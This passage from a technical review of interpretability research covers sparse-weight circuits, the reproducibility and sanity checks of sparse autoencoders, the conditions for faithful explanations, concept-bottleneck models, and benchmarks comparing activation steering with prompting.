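where c sets the price of a node. Switching a mask between 0 and 1 gives training no slope to follow, so the method adjusts a continuous score behind each mask as if the switch were gradual. The researchers usually wanted the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

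This search is a post-hoc method because it happens after training and leaves the weights unchanged. Sparse training makes the search easier. Leo Gao, who led the project, takes a similar view in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He considers having to train a new model a downside, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

### How much smaller are the circuits?

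The team ran the same search on sparse and dense models that predicted the training text about equally well. The sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges on average. However, the models were not matched on compute, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability.

The circuits are sufficient for their tasks almost by design, because the search selects nodes that can do the task while all others are fixed at their averages. Testing whether the circuits are necessary is more informative, because the search does not optimize for that. When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on its task collapsed.

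In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Longer training improved predictions but generally produced larger circuits. The team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

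### A circuit that closes strings

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. The circuit for closing strings works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron has a positive activation if the mark is double and a negative one if it is single.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

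The key at each earlier token is the quote detector, the query at the current token is roughly constant, and the value, which the head carries forward, is the quote type. For example, let the query be 2 and the key 3 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the others score 0, so the mark receives

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10) = 98%

of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98. A positive output makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative output makes it close with a single one.

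The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It explains why the head attends to the opening mark, whereas a standard attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed. Gao and colleagues also emphasise that each circuit is global, meaning it covers every prompt in the task.

They also checked parts of this account on ordinary code. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's contribution raised it by 0.000147. The simplified head therefore kept about four fifths of the original head's effect on loss outside the task. One of the head's output nodes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though the researchers chose it as an especially clean example.

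### A circuit that counts brackets, badly

In the second task, the model has to close a list of numbers with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The model first detects opening brackets. An attention head then attends equally to all tokens, and so averages this detector over the text so far. It writes the average to a residual channel that represents how deeply the list is nested. A second head makes the model write two closing brackets if this value is high enough.

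An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
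| Flat list after a comment with a stray opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two mistakes, then produced both. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. On long nested lists, the full, unpruned model wrote one bracket instead of two, and the mistake tracked the falling value in the nesting channel. These results are stronger evidence than the ablation tests because predictions made from the circuit held for the full model on inputs that the search had never used.

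Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so a small sparse model can help researchers find weaknesses in dense ones. But the shared failure doesn't prove that dense models also average their brackets, since other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

The published circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because the researchers simplified it by hand. For instance, a later attention layer wrote much the same information to the nesting channel as the first head did, so they removed that layer's contribution and strengthened the first head's to compensate. To check this change, they replaced the later contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier one, which raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token. Deleting the later contribution without compensating raised it by 0.004. The researchers warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely.

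### What the small circuits leave out

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

The researchers hope that people will eventually be able to trace circuits through the weights without choosing a task first. They therefore counted all the edges attached to the parts they had interpreted, including those that the task doesn't need:

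| Circuit | Edges attached to its parts | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | It would probably be difficult |

Two of the three circuits may be too entangled to find this way, even though all three were chosen for their simplicity. On more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models.

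A small circuit can also contain nodes that are hard to describe. Some carry information in how active they are, like the node for nesting, which has different levels of activity outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. When the team allowed each node only two values, circuits tended to work better in models with more nonzero weights. But circuits are smaller in models with fewer nonzero weights, so how sparse a model should be depends on whether interpretability is measured by circuit size or by how well circuits work with two-valued nodes.

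Gao and colleagues also regard ablation to the average as an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each deleted node's activation with its activations on random training texts, because an irrelevant node should be able to take any of these values. In early experiments, this test was much harder to pass.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with small models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks.

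Drori also found that the search can make circuits look smaller than they are. Removing nodes shrinks the activation that reaches the final normalisation step, which then amplifies what is left. A few nodes can therefore produce an effect that takes many nodes in the full model. When Drori fixed the amplification at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold difference holds under a stricter search.

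### Does it matter when the weights disappear?

Deleting weights from a finished model would take much less compute than training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tests whether this makes circuits smaller in a vision transformer, a model that processes images. After 70% and 90% of the weights were deleted, circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights. This is roughly the reduction expected from deleting weights everywhere, and the circuits did not occupy a smaller share of the remaining weights. When circuits had to match the model's behaviour equally well, the circuits of several pruned models contained slightly more of the nodes than those of the original model.

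This suggests that a model learns to rely on fewer connections only if the constraint is applied during training. But the comparison with OpenAI's results is loose, because the pruned models processed images and kept at least 10% of their weights, while OpenAI's sparsest models kept about 0.1%.

Ordinary language models may also be easier to read than the dense baseline implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the MLP neurons of existing models give as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and traces circuits through these neurons. The comparison is with SAEs, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, but it weakens the assumption that neurons in dense models are too tangled to use.

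### Can researchers explain individual weights?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from single weights instead of tasks. They set one MLP weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

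Two checks test a guess. Recovery measures how much of the damage disappears if the weight works only where the function says it matters. Inverse measures how much disappears if the weight works only everywhere else. Both use the formula

1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only on the tokens the function selects lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8, and the pass mark is 0.75. A function that selects every token would also pass, so the researchers reject any function that selects more than half of all tokens.

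They then scored the best function for each weight on ten new samples of text. A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its average score is reliably high:

| Model | Pass on the original text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

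These are shares of the nonzero weights. The robust shares for the two sparse models, 9.6% and 15.0%, span a lower range than the 12 to 31% in the paper's abstract. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories, because OpenAI's model and Pythia-70m differ in training data as well as sparsity.

Sparse models did much better than dense models on this test, but most of their nonzero weights still failed it. Among the nonzero weights with the largest effects, about a quarter were robustly interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations only because they count the zeros, which have no effect to explain.

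The functions can only examine nearby tokens, so the test probably misses some weights that have a clear meaning. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could examine only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the function could also examine the eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

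Explaining single weights can reveal details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers in general, but several of its nine input weights responded to different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. However, a function that passes the test predicts only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does then.

### Other readable architectures

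An earlier approach changed the neurons instead of their connections. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced softmax linear units, which multiply each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

output = x × softmax(x).

With two neurons and inputs of 4 and 1, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of 3.81 and 0.05. A strong neuron reduces a weak one's output to nearly zero, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, more neurons responded to a single recognisable concept, and the model predicted text as well as before. This makes individual neurons easier to label but does not reduce the number of connections between them.

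A mixture of experts divides an MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Anyone can see which experts handled a token, but developers usually train routers to spread the work evenly, so an expert need not have a recognisable speciality. The survey by Gao and colleagues, published at the ACL conference in 2026, describes three ways to make experts more readable:

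| Design | Examples | What becomes easier to read |
|---|---|---|
| Make most neurons inside each expert inactive | MoE-X | The features that an expert uses |
| Use a very large number of small experts | MONET, MxD | The speciality of each expert |
| Route tokens by task or language family | THOR-MoE, Apollo-MoE | The reason for choosing an expert |

MONET and MxD can have hundreds of thousands of experts because they build them from shared parts. For example, two lists of 500 parts give 500 × 500 = 250,000 combinations. The experts play a role similar to that of SAE latents, except that they do the model's own computation instead of approximating it. With so many experts, however, the router can easily overuse some and rarely use others.

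According to the survey, sparse features can still have several meanings, and most of these architectures have been tested only at small or moderate sizes. The OpenAI team would like to combine experts with sparse weights. Each token would then use only part of the model, so they hope the whole model could have more nonzero weights without bringing back superposition.

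## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

An explanation's labels and its predicted effects need separate tests, because one can be right when the other is wrong. Suppose an explanation attributes the answer 95 to a latent labeled "the sum ends in 5". The label might not describe what activates the latent, or suppressing the latent might not change the answer as predicted. Anthropic's researchers found that this label was too broad, but correcting it did not change the effect they should expect from suppressing the latent. A label can also be accurate when the predicted effect is wrong, since a linear probe can detect politics perfectly in a model that doesn't use that information.

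### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues use the term causal faithfulness for correct predictions about interventions. They call an explanation semantically faithful if its labels are right and it covers enough of the output. They break these ideas down into five conditions, and an explanation can fail any one of them while meeting the rest:

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails only this condition |
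|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables are part of the computation that produces the output | A readable second model predicts every effect of masking a word in the prompt, but editing its variables does nothing to the original |
| Agreement | The predicted effect of an intervention matches the observed effect | The explanation predicts that removing "politics" will lower the logit of "vote" by 3.6, but it falls by 1.0 because later layers compensate |
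| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | A researcher replaces a word with a vector of zeros and predicts the result correctly, but the model may be reacting to an input unlike any in training |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes the variable | A "sports" variable also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The variables account for enough of the output | Every named concept is correct, but together they supply 5% of the logit and the residual term supplies the rest |

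Agreement has a simple formula:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

In the "vote" example, the difference is 2.6, so the explanation fails unless the tolerance ξ is at least that large. Whoever applies the definition has to choose ξ, the minimum coverage and the set of interventions, so the same model can meet the conditions for small edits but fail them for large ones.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't guarantee agreement, because a latent can help to rebuild an activation without having a causal role. Madsen and colleagues conclude from this that SAEs violate agreement, but that is too strong, since researchers can measure agreement. Ameisen and colleagues did so for transcoders, with partial success, by comparing their graphs with the effects of ablating latents.

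### Do two sparse autoencoders find the same latents?

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

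Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.85 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825. Pairing A1 with B1, the most similar pair, would leave A2 with B2 and lower the average to 0.5.

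Paulo and Belrose ran the matching once on encoder vectors and once on decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, both times. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly with more seeds. With nine SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents may remain unique however many SAEs a researcher trains.

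Many of these unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

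Some researchers had hoped to verify claims such as "a model will never lie" by listing every feature in the model, but one SAE evidently doesn't provide a complete list. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE latents as a useful way to divide up activations, without claiming that they are the model's true features.

### How serious is the disagreement?

Earlier studies had found more agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed in the three layers it tested. Paulo and Belrose mention work on GPT-2 that found more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds, but those SAEs had fewer latents and used ReLU instead of TopK. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs also shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Longer training increased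 the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

An SAE can be more stable across training runs without being more accurate. Feature absorption lowers the training loss, so every run could learn the same gaps. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so similar latents in neighbouring layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

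In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information the SAE needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface forms of the text.

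They also found that the unstable latents were not simply noise. In artificial data, different SAEs recovered the same subspace but divided it differently. For example, suppose a model uses a plane to represent one property. One SAE may cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can rebuild every point in the plane, but each latent's nearest counterpart in the other SAE is 60 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, none of the six latents would count as shared.

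This makes seed dependence less alarming for general descriptions of a model, but it remains a problem for labels, because researchers label single latents, which still vary between runs. Rare surface forms also matter to an auditor, since a backdoor trigger can be a string as short as "2024". *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that good functional performance in an SAE doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

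SAEs of different sizes also learn different latents, as Leask and colleagues found when they doubled an SAE's size. Paulo and Belrose also describe a "meta-SAE", which breaks an SAE's latents down into more specific ones. There may therefore be no natural size at which each latent represents one indivisible feature. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to address this by learning several levels of detail at once, but the researcher still chooses the levels.

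### Would a random model or dictionary pass?

A test is informative only if something meaningless would fail it. Automated interpretability scores don't meet this standard, since Heap and colleagues showed that latents from random transformers can also score well. One likely reason is that even a random transformer gives the token "Texas" its own starting vector. A latent can therefore respond reliably to "Texas", and receive an accurate description, in a model that has learned nothing about Texas.

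The score measures whether a description predicts when a latent is active, but not whether training produced the pattern. Linear probes need the same control. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised representations.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random instead. In one baseline the decoder directions stay frozen, and in another the encoder does. A "soft-frozen" baseline allows only small adjustments to the decoder directions. The tests compare these baselines with fully trained SAEs:

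| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much its predictions change | Frozen SAEs did modestly worse than trained ones, and soft-frozen SAEs closely matched or sometimes beat trained ReLU SAEs |
| Train classifiers on the five most useful latents for each concept | Frozen SAEs were 3–8% behind trained ones |

According to Madsen and colleagues, random baselines also matched trained SAEs at causal editing, where researchers change latents to change the output. This is the most worrying result, because editing is supposed to show that the model uses a latent.

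However, an edit can succeed even if its direction is imprecise. Suppose politics has the direction (1, 0), an unrelated feature has the direction (0, 1), and a latent points along (0.5, 0.87). Adding the latent's direction at strength 2 raises politics by 1, as the correct direction would at strength 1, but it also raises the unrelated feature by 1.74. A test that measures only politics would score both edits equally. To distinguish them, the test would also have to measure side effects or require a specific new answer, as in Lindsey and colleagues' swap of "Texas" for "California".

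These baselines are also only partly random. The frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder, which can learn to detect useful patterns, and the classifiers use only the encoder's activations. The results therefore show that common metrics are poor at distinguishing learned directions from random ones, not that the learned directions are arbitrary. Anyone who cites a high SAE score as evidence of faithfulness should also report a frozen SAE's score on the same test.

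### When more than one explanation fits

Even an explanation that passes every test may not be the only one to do so. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies this problem, called non-identifiability, in networks that learned Boolean functions such as "A and B". The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one. They found several kinds of ambiguity:

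- Several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network under intervention.
- One algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

Redundancy can produce several circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose two neurons each compute "A and B", and the output is 1 if either is active. Each neuron is sufficient on its own, so a search for the smallest circuit could return either one. Further ablations would expose the redundancy, because ablating one neuron changes nothing but ablating both destroys the behaviour.

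Experiments cannot resolve some other ambiguities. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means "true". If 1 means "false", the same neuron computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Both readings predict the same number after any intervention.

Several explanations can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. Another response is to require several complementary kinds of evidence. How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the explanation will be used. One working direction is enough to steer a model towards more formal text, but finding one circuit that doesn't use race isn't enough to show that the model never uses it, because race could still affect the output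 by another route.

The experiments show that ambiguity can be widespread in small networks, but nobody can list every explanation of a large language model to check how common it is there. It could be more common because a large model has more parts to combine into explanations, or less common because the model has more behaviours on which a wrong explanation could fail.

### Do built-in explanations pass the same tests?

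In Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, the concept vectors are part of the sum that produces each logit, so the model itself uses the concepts in its final step. When someone edits a concept's activation there, the predicted change in the logits matches the actual change exactly, provided the residual is kept at its old value. Recalculating the residual would restore whatever the edit removed.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole passage. Once the edit has changed one token, that token becomes part of the input for the next, and the original contributions no longer determine the result. The guarantee also doesn't cover Steerling's usual method of steering, which adds a concept vector to the activations in earlier layers, because the effect then passes through nonlinear steps before it reaches the concept module. Before mid-training, some concepts never responded to such edits, so knowing a concept's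 vector wasn't enough to predict the effect.

Validity also depends on whether the model was trained with the intervention being used. Steerling was trained on text with masked words, and instruction tuning continued to mask the user's messages as well as the replies so that masking a word in the prompt would still match its training. Setting a concept to 0 or 1 also matches the output layer's training, because teacher forcing often supplied those values. Training added concept vectors to earlier layers only in the steering phases.

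None of this makes the labels correct. Madsen and colleagues' naming study, which did not test Steerling's own variables, offers some evidence that the names aren't arbitrary. Names from the Atlas pipeline scored higher than human-written ones by more than 0.5 points out of 5 when the word list was moderately or highly coherent, but by only 0.22 when it was not. If the language model had just invented plausible names, its advantage should not have depended on how coherent the words were. But agreement among the annotators was moderate, and they were unanimous about whether a list was coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

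### What would a second training run show?

Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods face a further problem because many models can perform equally well while computing differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They cite Brunet and colleagues (2022), in whose work models with nearly the same accuracy received contradictory explanations, with a feature counting for a prediction in one model and against it in another. Madsen and colleagues propose fixing the concept list before training, so that every run uses the same terms.

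A fixed list of concepts makes runs easier to compare, because "politics" in one run corresponds to "politics" in the next without the Hungarian algorithm being needed to pair them. But the "politics" variable could carry extra information about nationality in one run and not in the other. The list also doesn't show that the model would have learned those concepts without supervision. Steerling's unknown concepts have no names to match, so they could vary between runs as SAE latents do.

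Retraining an SAE with a new seed gives a second explanation of the same model, so a disagreement casts doubt on at least one of the explanations. Retraining a concept bottleneck gives a second model, whose explanation could differ from the first and also be right. A useful seed test for concept bottlenecks would therefore check whether each named concept is active on the same passages, promotes similar tokens and has similar effects when edited.

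A random-label test would be just as informative. Researchers could shuffle the concept labels among the training passages and retrain the model. The concepts should then stop matching their names, and the known concept alignment score should fall. The exact decomposition of the logits would still hold, and the contribution score might stay high because the unknown concepts can still reconstruct much of the activation. Any metric that barely changed would be poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

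No seed test or random-label test of a concept-bottleneck language model appears to have been published, and no outside group appears to have replicated Steerling's results. The closest substitute is Guide Labs' own scaling study, in which all four interpretability metrics improved with compute in both diffusion models and left-to-right models. But these metrics are averages, so they could stay the same while individual concepts changed meaning. The study's confidence intervals come from resampling the errors of the fitted curves, not from repeated training runs.

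It used two curves to forecast Steerling's independence loss, for which lower is better. The curve based on compute predicted 2.16, and the one based on model size and training tokens predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, better than the first forecast and worse than the second. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of either gap is due to chance. Training the full model again would be expensive, but the scaling study included models with as few as 10 million parameters, not counting the concept module, and repeating some of those would be a start.

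### What is guaranteed and what needs measuring

The approaches differ most in what they guarantee about the variables and least in what they guarantee about the labels:

| Condition | Concept bottleneck (Steerling) | Weight-sparse transformer | SAE or transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Secured for the final sum | Secured, because the circuit's parts belong to the model | Not secured, because the latents belong to a separate network |
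| Agreement | Exact for edits to the final sum, otherwise needs measuring | Needs measuring, for example by ablation | Needs measuring |
| Validity | Supported by training for masked words and, since mid-training, for added concept vectors | Needs checking, because ablation can create unfamiliar states | Needs checking for the same reason |
| Interpretation | Needs measuring | Needs measuring | Needs measuring |
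| Coverage | Needs measuring | Needs measuring for each task | Needs measuring |

A concept bottleneck has one advantage when researchers test its labels. The names and descriptions exist before training, so researchers can decide in advance which passages should activate "politics" and which should not. An SAE latent gets its label from passages that activated it, so a fair test needs new passages.

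## Which approach gives better control over what a model writes?

To be useful for writing, steering has to add the intended concept, leave the rest of the answer intact, and do both better than a prompt that asks for the concept. Clumsy text about baseball is enough to confirm the label of a "baseball" latent, but it doesn't meet this standard. Editing the activations of ordinary models has rarely beaten prompting. Steerling-8B, which has its concepts built in, comes close to prompting, but on a different and more lenient test.

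### Prompting against activation edits

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared post-hoc steering with prompting and fine-tuning, using the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers per model, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. Methods that need training data got 144 labelled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

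To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and used each method to work the concept into the answers. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and measured the result on the other five. The score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. Wang and colleagues later used the same score in their study of 90 SAEs.

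An example from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same ratings, shows why the type of average matters. They asked a model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while clamping a "China" latent, and it recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The answer got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. Its ordinary average is 1, the same as for an answer rated 1 on everything, but its harmonic mean is 0 because it ignored the instruction.

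These are the average scores out of 2, with the two layers of each model combined:

| Method | How it steers | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept before the instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
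| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained to detect the concept and to steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Adds the difference between two average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | Adds a latent's decoder direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction a classifier learned | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting tied with the best kind of fine-tuning on the smaller model and was well ahead on the larger one. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this baseline somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Their objection is reasonable for testing whether an SAE has learned real features, but it matters less for controlling the text, because a user can always write a prompt.

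Difference of means also beat SAEs, though less decisively than the averages suggest. It won 59% of concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.940, but among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE latent for each concept by how well it detected the concept in their labelled examples, instead of by its Neuronpedia description. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad descriptions therefore can't be the only reason that SAEs steered poorly, and a latent that detects a concept well may still do little to make the model write about it.

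### Choosing latents by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used many latents of the wrong kind. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular tokens. In the Gemma 2 models, input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, and few latents were both.

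To find output features, they first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the output layer's vector for every token, a technique called the logit lens, and list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The output score is the resulting increase in

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked token on the list. If "hair" becomes the most likely next token with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. If the best token on the list is still far down the ranking with a tiny probability, the score is close to 0. The test takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

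A latent for the word "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A "hair" latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength led the model to write a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

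Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, compared with the researchers' own run of the AxBench latents in the second row. The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the last row with the first. The second row uses the same latents as AxBench but already scores higher than the first, perhaps because the researchers drew different instructions or the language model's ratings vary.

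Some of this gain comes from leaving weak concepts out of the average. Suppose an SAE scores 0.1 on six concepts and 0.6 on four, for an average of 0.3. Dropping the six weak concepts raises the average to 0.6, although no concept has become easier to steer. A threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of the latents in a random sample from Gemma's layers, and the best results used a stricter one. The scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting still cover every concept. The filter helps identify latents that steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may only learn that the available latent won't work.

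Using several latents for one concept is a possible way around this, but work on ranking latents, including *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, has mostly tested them one at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested combinations with several ranking methods on three tasks. With every method, steering eventually stopped improving as the researchers added more top-ranked latents. Beyond some number, latents with little or negative effect outweighed the helpful ones.

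### Choosing latents with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with their matches between latents and Stack Exchange tags. They tested the matches on Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with tags from 11 forums on subjects from cooking to law. For each match, they tried 20 clamping strengths on 20 instructions and chose the strength by cross-validation, rotating which instructions they used to choose it and which they used to score it.

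For several forums, the steering scores were about as high as AxBench's LoRA scores, which were close to 0.6 on this model. Randomly chosen latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions again did poorly. The tag-matched latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so the method improved the choice of latents as well as their descriptions.

Prompting still scored higher overall, but SAEs nearly matched it on the concept rating alone. The SAEs were therefore getting the right subject into the text, and lost points because the edit damaged the rest of the answer.

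The match with LoRA is less certain than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on their own concepts. A tag like "baseball" is easier to write about than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting improved when they switched to tags, and LoRA might have too. Their method also keeps only the 50 best matches, so it benefits from selection just as the output score does. When they tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with another set of SAEs, they couldn't steer the model well.

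The improvement also depends on labelled data, since people had tagged the posts. SAEs are attractive partly because they learn latents without labels, but choosing which latents to use required labels here. A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can also use ReFT-r1 or LoRA.

SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered roughly as well as denser ones from the same collection. This fits with the study of 90 SAEs, which didn't show that sparser SAEs steer better. Adding the output score to the selection helped only modestly.

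### Lenses, probes and SAEs on simple topics

An earlier comparison, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), ranked the methods differently. It tested SAEs, linear probes, steering vectors and two kinds of lens on four small models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The tests used ten easily detected topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?"

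The logit lens turns an activation into a score for every token. To steer with it, the researchers set the score for "yoga" above all the others and converted the scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the output layer. The tuned lens works in the same way after a learned linear correction. The main measure, intervention success, was the share of outputs that contained the chosen word. Because a given strength means different things in different methods, they compared edits by their relative size,

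length of (new activation − old activation) / length of old activation.

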